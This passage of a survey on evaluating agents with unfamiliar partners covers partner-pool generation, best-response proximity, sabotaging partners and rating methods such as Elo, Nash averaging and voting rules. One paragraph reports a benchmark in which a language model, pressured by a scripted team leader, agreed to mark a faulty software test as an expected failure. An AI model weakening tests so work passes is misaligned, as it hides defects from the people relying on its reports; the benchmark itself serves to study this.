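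Whatever the source of the partners, the evaluator must decide whether to publish the pool. Canaan and colleagues point out that developers can tailor an agent to a known pool, while other researchers can't reproduce results from a secret one. They prefer to publish a program that generates a new pool for each experiment. The partners must vary within each pool and also between pools. If every run produced the same partners, an agent could recognise each one and play a prepared reply. The group's Hanabi generator divides behaviour into 400 niches, based on how often an agent gives hints and how sure it is of a card before playing it, and searches for the best agent in each niche.

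### How ZSC-Eval builds a pool

*ZSC-Eval* also generates partners automatically, but selects them by the response they call for. The evaluator first lists events in the game, such as taking an onion, picking up a dish or standing still. The toolkit then samples a reward that favours or discourages a few of them:

partner's reward = game reward + the sum of (weight × 1 if the event happens, 0 if not)

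In Overcooked, the weight for taking a dish from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10, and at most three events have a nonzero weight. A partner with a weight of −20 for dishes learns to leave them to its teammate. The partner's reward still includes the game reward, so it has a reason to cooperate.

For each sampled reward, the toolkit trains two agents together. The partner receives the sampled reward, while the other agent receives only the ordinary game reward and so learns an approximate best response to the partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues generated up to 194 pairs per kitchen this way and dropped any that couldn't deliver a single soup.

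Many of the remaining partners are alike, so the toolkit selects a smaller set. Partners can behave differently and still call for the same response, so picking those whose behaviour differs most may leave redundant partners in the set. Suppose two cooks only fetch onions, one by the upper route and the other by the lower route, in a kitchen wide enough that nobody gets in the way. The best teammate for either cook puts the soup in dishes and serves it. An agent that can do only this would do well with both, and adding ten more onion fetchers would not reveal that it can't do anything else.

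*ZSC-Eval* therefore compares the best responses. It describes each one by a list of numbers, θ, that records how often each event happens when the best response plays with its partner. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The toolkit puts these similarities in a matrix K and calculates its determinant, a single number that is larger when the lists point in more different directions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it best-response diversity. For two partners it is:

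det K = (θ₁·θ₁) × (θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)²

For example, suppose the only events are serving soup and fetching onions, and the counts are scaled so that each list has length 1. If one partner's best response is a teammate who only serves, (1, 0), and another's is a teammate who only fetches, (0, 1), the dot product is 0 and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0² = 1. If the second partner's best response is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the dot product is 0.8 and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If both partners had the same best response, the determinant would be 0.

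There are far too many possible sets to check them all, so the toolkit draws sets at random, each with probability proportional to its determinant, and keeps the best one it finds. In the example, it is about 2.8 times as likely to draw the first pair as the second.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that this procedure produced more varied best responses than selection by the partners' own behaviour. This is unsurprising, since the procedure maximises that variety. Their finding that the selected partners also behaved more differently from one another is more informative.

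The determinant has two weaknesses as a measure of variety. The published formula uses event counts without scaling them to equal length, so best responses with more events raise the determinant even if they are no more different from each other. Doubling every count in the second pair would raise its determinant from 0.36 to 5.76. The determinant is also always zero when a set has more partners than counted events, so a larger pool needs a longer event list.

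According to *JaxAHT*, partners with different trained best responses may still behave almost identically. Their best responses can differ because each is so fragile that a slight change in the partner disrupts it. *JaxAHT* therefore checked its pool by pairing every partner with every other partner's best response to see whether scores fell, and by training a classifier to tell the pairs apart by how they played.

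Finally, *ZSC-Eval* adds less skilled partners. For each selected partner, it looks for an earlier checkpoint with which the best response earns about half as many points as it does with the finished partner. The final pools contain 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen. Researchers still use this kind of pool. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods by pairing them with 12 partners trained to prefer certain behaviours.

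### Measuring proximity to the best response

A low score can mean that the agent under test played badly or that its partner was too weak for anyone to do well. *ZSC-Eval* separates the two by dividing the agent's score by the best response's score with the same partner. Using J for the mean score of a pair, as before:

Best-Response Proximity = J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

Suppose an agent earns 150 points with a partner whose best response earns 200, and 40 points with a weak partner whose best response also earns 40. Its proximity is 0.75 with the first partner and 1.0 with the second. Dividing by the best response's score keeps high-scoring partners from dominating the average, which can change how agents rank.

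Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine the results using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This makes the combined score less sensitive to outliers, but it also hides failures, since an agent could score zero with two of ten partners without affecting the combined score. They recommend reporting the spread of scores as well.

The best response is a trained agent, so it may fall short of the true maximum. In the *JaxAHT* experiments, agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with a partner than the supposed best response, which had trained with that partner alone. If the true maximum in the example were 250 points instead of 200, the agent's proximity would be 0.6 instead of 0.75. *JaxAHT* therefore raised each maximum to the highest score that any agent had reached with that partner. This reduces the error, but the measure then depends on which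 agents have been tested so far.

Even with exact best responses, a proximity of 1.0 with every partner may be impossible. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two players who each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose differently. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, each has a perfect best response, but an agent that doesn't know which partner it has can average only 0.5 across the two, however skilled it is.

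Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the measure to test self-play and six methods designed for new partners. They split the pool at its median self-play score and found that the methods fell further short of the best response with the expert half. Training with a larger population also helped less with experts. They suggest that the methods don't generate enough different expert partners to learn from. Raw points could hide this weakness, because an agent may score higher with an expert than with a beginner and still fall further short of the best possible score.

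Two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, were no use for comparing methods, because the methods scored about the same in each and plain self-play did well. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can cook and serve alone. In Forced Coordination, one player has the ingredients and plates and the other has the pots and the serving area, so there are few ways to divide the work. The differences between methods grew when Wang, Zhang and colleagues added recipes or built kitchens where players had to pass items in both directions or share a narrow corridor. *JaxAHT* later left Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination out of its comparison because they showed so little difference between methods.

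### Overlap with the training partners

Test partners that an agent has never met may still be of a kind it trained with. Knott and colleagues trained some agents with imitations of people, some with hand-written planners designed to behave like people, and some with a mixture. The mixture raised the average score in their test, most likely, as they note, because the test pool was also half imitations and half planners. In targeted tests of unusual situations, agents trained with the mixture did about as well as those trained with imitations alone.

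Simmons and colleagues measured the effect in the landing game. They trained each agent with one of four kinds of partner, then tested it with new partners of all four kinds. In the table, population-based training means learning within a large group of agents that develop together.

| Source of the training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
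| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Ordinary joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Agents from population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play lost 35 and 48 points, respectively, when the kind of partner changed. The smaller loss for agents from ordinary joint training could be due to chance. Agents trained with partners that had human-like limits scored higher after the change, mostly because those partners were the hardest for every agent. When Simmons and colleagues compared the agents on partners new to all of them, those trained with limited partners did no better than those from population-based training or Fictitious Co-Play.

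One of the methods *ZSC-Eval* tests, Hidden-utility Self-Play, trains with partners that are rewarded for particular events, as the evaluation partners are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two ways of making partners are analogous, though theirs allows a narrower range of rewards and selects partners differently. Hidden-utility Self-Play came first in 48 per cent of the Overcooked rankings, more than any other method. It may well be the best method, but results from this pool can't rule out that it benefited from being tested with partners like those it trained with.

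In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to adapt to a partner by reading its recent games with that partner. They took training partners from Hidden-utility Self-Play and chose test partners with the *ZSC-Eval* procedure. To check whether the two sets overlapped, they paired partners from each set with best responses to partners from the other. Scores were high only when partners played with their own best responses, so memorising the training responses would not have been enough to do well with the test partners.

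Wang, Chuang and colleagues also compared the partners' choices in 10,000 random game states, using a measure of difference that is 0 for identical behaviour. Training and test partners differed by 0.33, and a random player differed from the test partners by 0.30. They conclude that the training partners resembled the test partners less than a random player did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random player gives every move some probability and so always partly agrees with any partner, whereas two decisive players can disagree completely. The pairing test is better evidence, although both sets of partners were still built with the same method and similar lists of events.

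Developers can also adapt an agent to the test pool without training on it, by trying many settings and keeping those that score best. *JaxAHT* compared up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using a third set of partners, separate from the training and test partners. Reporting results for each kind of partner also helps. In *ROTATE*, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with ordinary self-play partners, which resemble its training population, and an overall average would not show this.

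### Partners that sabotage

Some methods for generating varied partners reward them for failing with strangers. BRDiv, an older method with a name close to *ZSC-Eval*'s measure, trains several partners and a best response for each. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses weights that give each partner this training score:

2 × score with its own best response − 0.5 × the sum of its scores with the other best responses

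With ten partners, a partner that earns 100 points with its own best response and 50 with each of the nine others scores 200 − 225 = −25. If it still earned 100 with its own best response but nothing with the others, it would score 200. It can do this by developing a distinct style of play, as the designers want, or by learning to recognise when it is playing with one of the others and sabotaging the game.

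Requiring partners to reach a minimum score with their best response doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best response keeps its distance and scores highly, so the robot meets the minimum. But once another teammate comes too close, nobody can finish a dish. The same behaviour could come from a safety rule or from training that rewarded the robot for failing with unfamiliar teammates. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore define sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score better on it by becoming useless in situations that arise only with the agent under test.

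Their method, ROTATE, also looks for partners that the agent struggles with, but it rewards them for still being able to succeed with some teammate from every situation that comes up. They tested this in a five-round game with a move that ends play and takes a point from both players. Among partners trained only to maximise the agent's shortfall over the whole game, the last one almost always chose this move in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while the ROTATE partner almost never chose it.

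The *ROTATE* and *JaxAHT* test pools both include partners trained with BRDiv, so some low scores may reflect sabotage by the partner. To check a suspicious partner, an evaluator could replace the agent under test halfway through a game with a best response trained to take over from such positions. If the new pair recovers, the agent had a fair chance to do well but failed to use it. If the new pair doesn't recover, the evaluator should keep the partner only if the agent is likely to meet similar ones in use, which might include a kitchen robot with a safety stop.

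*ZSC-Eval* guards against sabotage by keeping the game reward and removing pairs that never deliver a soup, but similarly built pools can still contain useless partners. In three of the five kitchens used in *CooT*, even the best response scored zero with one of the ten partners in the test pool. Wang, Chuang and colleagues left these partners out of the proximity calculation to avoid dividing by zero.

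### Missing behaviours and near-duplicates

A pool built from a list of events can contain only behaviours that the list can express. The Overcooked list covers fetching, cooking, serving and standing still, but has no entry for reacting late or misjudging what a teammate is about to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the events need careful design and are hard to list completely. Simmons and colleagues considered rewarding traits such as caution or risk-taking in the landing game, but decided against it because such rewards would build in the designer's ideas about how people vary. They took their reaction delays from published measurements of people, but still had to choose which limits to include.

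If eight of ten partners are near-duplicates, the average mainly shows how well the agent plays with that one type. Wang, Nativi and colleagues compared candidates in a cross-play matrix and removed those that added no variety, which left 9 to 13 partners for each game.

With so few partners, an unlucky selection could change the results. To check this, Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested four methods in one Overcooked kitchen, using the pool they had selected for varied best responses and two pools drawn at random. The table includes Maximum Entropy Population, a method that trains with partners rewarded for varied play.

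| Method | Selected pool | Random pool 1 | Random pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

They conclude that the relative results are stable, which is true of simple imitation, which came last in all three pools. Among the other three methods, CooT moved from third to second to first, and Hidden-utility Self-Play fell from first to third. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, since the standard deviation for CooT in the last pool was 12.9 points across three training runs. The check therefore supports broadly separating weak methods from strong ones, but not ranking the strong ones. All three pools also came from the same kind of generator, so the check doesn't test whether the results would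 hold with hand-written bots or people.

### Difficult partners and tests of rare situations

Even a varied pool may never produce the situation in which an agent fails. Software engineers check for rare failures with unit tests, which set up a particular case and test whether the program handles it correctly. Knott and colleagues wrote unit tests for agents that play Overcooked. They found situations in which any sensible player would know what to do, placed the agent there with a chosen partner, and measured how often it did the right thing in 50 attempts.

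Some tests depend only on the state of the kitchen. For example, if a finished soup is sitting on a counter, the agent should deliver it whoever its partner is. Others depend on what the partner is doing. If the partner keeps trying to carry a soup through a passage that the agent is blocking, the agent should move. The hardest tests require memory. For example, if the partner has stopped moving altogether, the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

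None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. A hand-written planner scored 86 per cent on the kitchen tests, 95 per cent on the partner tests and 75 per cent on the memory tests, so the tasks were feasible. Starting training games from positions that had occurred in human play generally improved the test results, but it left the ordinary measure, the average score with a pool of 20 partners, unchanged or lower. An evaluator who looked only at that average would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in unusual situations.

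Such tests cover only what their designers think of, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also discarded situations with more than one reasonable move, although coordination is often hardest in those situations. An automatic search for difficult partners could find cases that the designers missed, but it needs limits. Without them, it could produce a hostile partner that stands in front of the serving area, and every agent would score zero. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues set one such limit on the training partners they generate by requiring that each partner always be able to succeed with someone. The same requirement would suit a test equally well.

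A partner can also be difficult because it changes. Wang, Chuang and colleagues let CooT get used to one partner, then switched it to another without warning. The partners were one that kept moving, one that preferred to stand still, and one that avoided picking up dishes. CooT took one to six games, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. An evaluation that keeps the same partner throughout would not measure this recovery time.

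*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using a programming task in which one of the software tests is wrong because it expects two different answers for the same input. The model must not change the tests. Its partner, a scripted team leader who wants to release the software, first asks it to mark the faulty test as an expected failure, then suggests a loophole, and finally offers to make the change personally. The model fails if it agrees to any of this or doesn't report the faulty test. In one run, the model found the fault by itself but agreed to the leader's request in the next round. In another version of the task, the leader gives the same facts without pushing, so evaluators can tell whether the pressure caused the failure.

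## From a table of pairings to a score or ranking

An evaluator who has paired every agent with every partner still has to decide which agent did best. The choice of formula can settle the matter even when every result is exact. Suppose that agents A and B each play a cooperative game with partners X and Y:

| | Partner X | Partner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 2 |
| Agent B | 5 | 6 |

A does very well with X and badly with Y, while B gets a middling score with both.

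### How much each partner counts

With equal weights, A averages 6 points and B averages 5.5. Now add a second partner that plays exactly like Y. A's average falls to (10 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.67 and B's rises to (5 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5.67, so B takes the lead although neither agent has changed. Let w be X's share of the games. Then:

A's average = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B's average = 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

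The averages are equal when X's share, w, is 4/9. A leads when w is larger, and B leads when it is smaller. Equal weights make sense if the agents will meet partners like X about as often as partners like Y, but the table can't show whether they will.

In a pool of any size, A's lead over B is the sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) over all partners. If A scores at least as well as B with every partner, no choice of weights can put A behind. If A also scores higher with at least one partner, game theorists say that A dominates B, and A leads unless all the weight falls on partners with which they score the same. But if B scores higher with even one partner, an evaluator can put B ahead by giving that partner enough weight.

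When neither agent leads with every partner, it helps to know how much the weights must change to reverse the ranking. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls the smallest such change the sign-flip radius. Starting from equal weights, A loses its lead once 5.6 percentage points of weight move from X to Y. Huang counts both the weight removed and the weight added, so the radius is 0.11. If one agent leads in every cell, the radius is infinite. Huang applies the measure to kinds of task, but the arithmetic is the same for partners. The calculation requires results for both agents with every partner included in the average. If A has never played with partner Z, comparing A and B on an average that includes Z requires guessing the missing score.

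### Mean, worst case and regret

The same two rows give different winners under other summaries.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | A |
| Worst case | 2 | 5 | B |
| Largest regret | 4 | 5 | A |

The mean is an agent's expected score with a partner drawn at random from the pool. The worst case is its lowest score with any partner in the pool, which matters when the partner is unpredictable and a failure would be serious. Regret is how far an agent scores below the better of the two agents with the same partner. B's regret with X is 10 − 5 = 5, and A's regret with Y is 6 − 2 = 4. An agent's largest regret is the most that someone could lose by choosing it before learning who the partner is. Average regret always ranks agents in the same order as the mean.

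Adding a second copy of Y changes neither the worst case nor the largest regret, since neither depends on how many partners produce a result. But a single cell can determine the ranking. If the pool gains a partner that refuses to play, both agents score zero with it, so both worst cases become 0 and the worst case no longer distinguishes A from B. The largest regrets don't change, because neither agent does better than the other with that partner.

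A ranking by regret can instead change when a third agent is added. If C scores 0 with X and 9 with Y, it raises the best score with Y from 6 to 9. A's largest regret then grows to 7 while B's stays at 5, so B overtakes A, even though C itself comes last on all three measures. Best-Response Proximity reduces this problem by using each partner's trained best response as the standard.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

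In a competitive game, the cells often hold only wins and losses, and evaluators commonly convert these into ratings. The Elo system, designed for chess, gives player i a rating rᵢ and predicts:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

Equal ratings predict a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 per cent. After each game the rating changes by K × (result − predicted chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is typically 16 or 32. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve in different units:

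P(i beats j) = e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(Rᵢ) + e^(Rⱼ))

Evaluators usually fit a rating model to all the games at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

These ratings are still in everyday use. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, run by the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, where language models play each other. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. With the weakest model set at 0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1,325 and o3 had 1,009, a gap that predicts Gemini would take about 86 per cent of the points in games between them. The platform uses other measures for its other games. For poker, it reports winnings, because a player can win most hands and still lose money. For Werewolf, a team game with secret roles, it estimates skill in each role separately, because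 a plain win rate mixes skill with the luck of which role a player gets.

A single rating per player can't represent a cycle. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always paper and another always scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when Elo ratings are fitted to results, each player's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Every player has one win in two matches, so all three get the same rating. The ratings predict a 50 per cent chance of winning for each player in every match, although the winner of every match is certain.

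Partial cycles occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including one version of AlphaGo with a value network and another with a policy network. The value version beat the policy version 70 per cent of the time, the policy version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60 per cent of the time. The Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. When they gave each program two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle, the extended ratings predicted the right favourite in all three.

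Copies of a player distort Elo ratings much as a second Y distorts the mean. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without a cycle, in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. With ten copies of B among the players, the close games involving B have the most influence on the ratings, and Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 per cent of the time.

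Copies can also help their owner by chance, even when the rating model is exactly right. Suppose two companies have equally good models. Each has a one-in-two chance of coming first, but if one company enters a second copy, its chance rises to two in three. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the lottery-ticket effect and prove that it rewards copying under fairly general conditions. They studied Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Margins on Arena are small enough for luck to matter, since the top model won only 58 per cent of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. They propose that each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so the company gains almost nothing from a lucky copy.

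### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent would not change the ratings. They first convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99 per cent win rate. Two imaginary players then each choose a mixture of agents to try to beat the other's mixture. The method finds the Nash equilibrium of this contest, or the most evenly spread one if there are several, and rates each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

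Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. The equilibrium mixture gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three have a rating of 0. If the evaluator adds a second C, the two copies share C's third and every rating stays at 0. A plain average of the log-odds changes to −1.15 for A and +1.15 for B. B then ranks first only because it beats the agent that now appears twice.

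The method also works on tables of agents and tasks. One imaginary player chooses agents to get a high score, and the other chooses tasks to keep the score low. If we treat the partners in the opening table as tasks, the equilibrium gives X a weight of 4/9 and Y a weight of 5/9, and both agents are rated 50/9, or about 5.56. Adding a second copy of Y doesn't change the ratings, because the two copies split the 5/9 between them. But the ratings don't rank A against B, because the equilibrium weights are exactly those at which they tie.

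Such ties are common, and they can depend on very little of the data. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight agents that had played 54 Atari games. The method gave weight to only four games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and a random player, it produced a different four-way tie, and only one of the original four games kept any weight. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, but Nash averaging put 86.5 per cent of the weight on web shopping and tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

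The scores must also be on a common scale. Without rescaling, the skiing game would have received all the weight in the Atari test, because its scores are large negative numbers. A small change in one result can also make a rating jump. In a three-agent example from Balduzzi and colleagues, every agent is rated 0 when the first agent narrowly loses to the third. If the first agent narrowly wins instead, the second agent's rating drops to about −1.5, even though its own results have barely changed.

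Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights from the user, who may have good reasons to choose others, and that its adversarial approach doesn't suit every purpose. This is a serious drawback for cross-play, because an evaluator who knows that 80 per cent of an agent's future partners will resemble X can't use that knowledge.

### Voting methods

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues propose treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. The scores then don't need a common scale, because the method never compares points across tasks. In the opening table, partner X counts as a vote for A and partner Y as a vote for B, so the agents tie. The agents would still tie if A scored 100 with X instead of 10. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues note that discarding the size of the scores may lose useful information. In cooperative games it often would, because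 a ranking treats a slightly slower soup delivery the same as a complete breakdown.

The choice of voting rule depends on which properties the evaluator wants. One is that an agent that wins a majority against every other agent, known as a Condorcet winner, should come first. Another is that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group should choose it too. No rule that always names its winners outright can guarantee both. A rule called maximal lotteries can, because it returns probabilities. Let M(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. The rule finds probabilities p such that, for any other probabilities q:

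the sum of p(a) × M(a, b) × q(b) over all pairs of agents ≥ 0

No other lottery would win a majority against a maximal lottery on average. A Condorcet winner receives a probability of 1, and three agents in an even cycle receive a third each.

In the Atari test, nine voting rules all ranked the agent Rainbow first, and adding the human and random players hardly changed the order of the original eight. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues also used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal, to test how well rankings from some games predicted the results of others. Copeland's rule, which is based on the majority contests an agent wins, predicted better than Elo, but the Borda count, another voting rule, predicted worse than Elo.

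Several of these rules, including maximal lotteries and ranked pairs, are clone-proof, which in voting theory means that copies of a candidate don't affect the outcome. If partners are the voters, the rule protects against copies of the agents under test but not against copies of partners. A second Y still gives B a majority of two to one. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues chose this so that evaluators could give some tasks more weight. An evaluator whose pool is full of near-duplicate partners must still remove the duplicates or reduce their weight.

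Clone-proof rules also require the votes to be known. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared ranking algorithms that learn from results as they arrive. When the researchers added eight clones to the original eight agents and checked only the order of the originals, ranking errors generally rose, especially near the top.

### Return and exploitability in repeated rock-paper-scissors

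A player can score well against a known population by exploiting its habits and still have a weakness that a new opponent could attack. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score players in two ways. Their population consists of 43 bots, most of them from programming competitions held around 2000. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The benchmark defines:

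population return = the player's average score against a randomly chosen bot

within-population exploitability = the highest average score that any bot achieves against the player

aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability

Random play is an equilibrium strategy in this game, so no opponent can expect to beat it, but it can't expect to beat any opponent either, even a bot that always plays rock. To do better, a player must predict its opponent's moves, and acting on those predictions may make its own moves predictable.

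| Player | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 | 135.14 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

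Phasenbott earns about 80 points more than Shofar against the population, but it loses to one of the bots by 111.71 points on average. The aggregate score, which weights return and exploitability equally, puts Shofar ahead. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues point out that other uses may call for other weights. Phasenbott would lead if a point of exploitability counted for less than about 0.85 points of return.

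Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had no training for the game. It predicted each opponent's next move from the history and played the move that would beat it. PopRL learned by playing both the 43 bots and another learning agent, so it was scored against opponents it had trained with. A related learner scored about 220 when it trained with the whole population, but only 120 to 130 against ten bots left out of its training.

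The exploitability figures are estimates too. Random play has a true exploitability of zero, but its estimate is 9.31 because the method takes the highest of many noisy averages. Estimates can also be too low, because the 43 bots miss some weaknesses. When Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat each bot, the population had exposed only about 75 per cent of the exploitability that these opponents did.

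### What changes when partners share a reward

Elo, Nash averaging between agents and exploitability all assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, so they don't fit a game like Overcooked, where two cooks deliver soup together and neither beats the other. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) ran cross-play in four games and used Elo only for Capture the Flag, where two teams compete. For a traffic game, a harvesting game and Overcooked, they reported the agents' rewards.

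Counting wins can also mislead when interests only partly conflict. Tit for Tat won both Axelrod tournaments, but it can never outscore its partner within a game because it defects only after the partner has defected. A player that always defects never scores less than its partner, so an Elo rating based on who scored more in each game would rank it above Tit for Tat.

Exploitability has no direct equivalent in a fully cooperative game, where a partner that lowers the agent's score also lowers its own. The nearest measure is the agent's lowest score with any partner, but that score may be low only because the partner sabotages the game. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues suggest extending their approach to Hanabi and Overcooked, but say that a different game may need new measures.

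Some rating methods do allow shared rewards. One is α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *α-Rank*. It imagines a population of m individuals for each seat in the game, all using the same strategy. Occasionally one individual tries another strategy, which either spreads through its population or dies out. If the new strategy earns Δ more than the old one, given what the other populations are playing, its chance of taking over is:

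(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The number α sets how strongly individuals prefer to copy success. The method calculates how much time the populations spend in each combination of strategies in the long run, and ranks the combinations by that time. Users raise α until the ranking stops changing. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third of the time. In a game where two people want to go out together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a film, the two matching choices get half each. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) also uses the method to rank combinations of strategies.

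When everyone receives the same reward, the time spent in a combination with score M is proportional to e^((m − 1)αM), so α-Rank orders the combinations by raw score. In the opening table, A with X comes first at 10 points, followed by B with Y, B with X, and A with Y. This ranking identifies the best team for players who can adapt to each other over many generations, but not the best agent for meeting strangers. In the cat-or-dog game, two agents with the same private code score 10 and would rank above any pair that scores 5 by lifting the curtain.

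Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, present the first clone-proof rating for any number of players with any mixture of shared and opposed interests. Clone-proof means that copying an agent or a partner leaves the ratings unchanged. An imagined mediator draws a strategy for each player from a joint distribution and recommends it to them. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff if its player ignored the mediator and always used that agent. The method chooses the distribution that makes the highest rating as low as possible, then repeats this step for the remaining agents. All ratings are zero or negative.

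For the opening table with a shared reward, the mediator recommends A with X one-sixth of the time and B with Y five-sixths of the time. Always using A would lose 4 points whenever the recommendation was B with Y, so A's rating is −4 × 5/6 = −3.33. Always using B would lose 5 points whenever the recommendation was A with X, so B's rating is −5 × 1/6 = −0.83. This method therefore ranks B first, whereas the plain average ranks A first and Nash averaging gives a tie.

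The method handles the cat-or-dog game better than α-Rank does because it rates lifting the curtain above using a code, which is the right order when the players are strangers. Suppose the first player has two codes and the second player has a matching way to read each one. The mediator recommends each matching pair half the time, and the players earn 10. A first player who always used the same code would match their partner half the time and average 0, a loss of 10. One who always lifted the curtain would earn 5, a loss of 5.

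Even so, the weights come from the structure of the game, not from a forecast of which partners the agent will meet. Y receives five-sixths of the weight in the opening table because B does only slightly better with Y than with X, so the mediator must recommend B with Y often enough that the partner would lose by always playing X. The mediator also matches each agent with a suitable partner, which strangers can't arrange for themselves.

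A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give the example that everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and it is unclear which one an evaluation should use. A common solution is to start from the most evenly spread mixture of strategies, but adding copies of a strategy distorts this mixture. If a player has strategies A and B and an evaluator adds eight copies of B, an even spread puts nine-tenths of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues correct this with a measure of spread that counts identical strategies as one. Different selection rules can still produce different ratings, and this choice comes up repeatedly in cooperative games, where several conventions often work equally well.

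## How rankings change with chance and with the partner pool

Two evaluators can score the same agents with the same formula and get different rankings. The difference may come from chance, since some players move at random and every training run starts from a random seed. It may also come from the evaluators using different partner pools. Running more games or training more agents reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for an unsuitable pool. The clearest evidence on both comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because researchers have rerun Axelrod's tournaments many thousands of times and with many different sets of players.

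### Chance in Axelrod's second tournament

Axelrod ran his second tournament once, with five games for each pair of entries. Some of the 63 entries make random choices, so another run would have produced different scores. Knight and colleagues restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same entries and game lengths. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent, and seven other entries won the rest.

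Borufsen's program usually behaves like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner looks random or very uncooperative, and starts to defect if so. It averaged 2.861 points a round, against 2.878 for Tit for Tat. After 25,000 reruns there is little doubt that Tit for Tat has the higher average in this field. But a single run can't reliably show such a small difference, and more than one run in three had a different winner.

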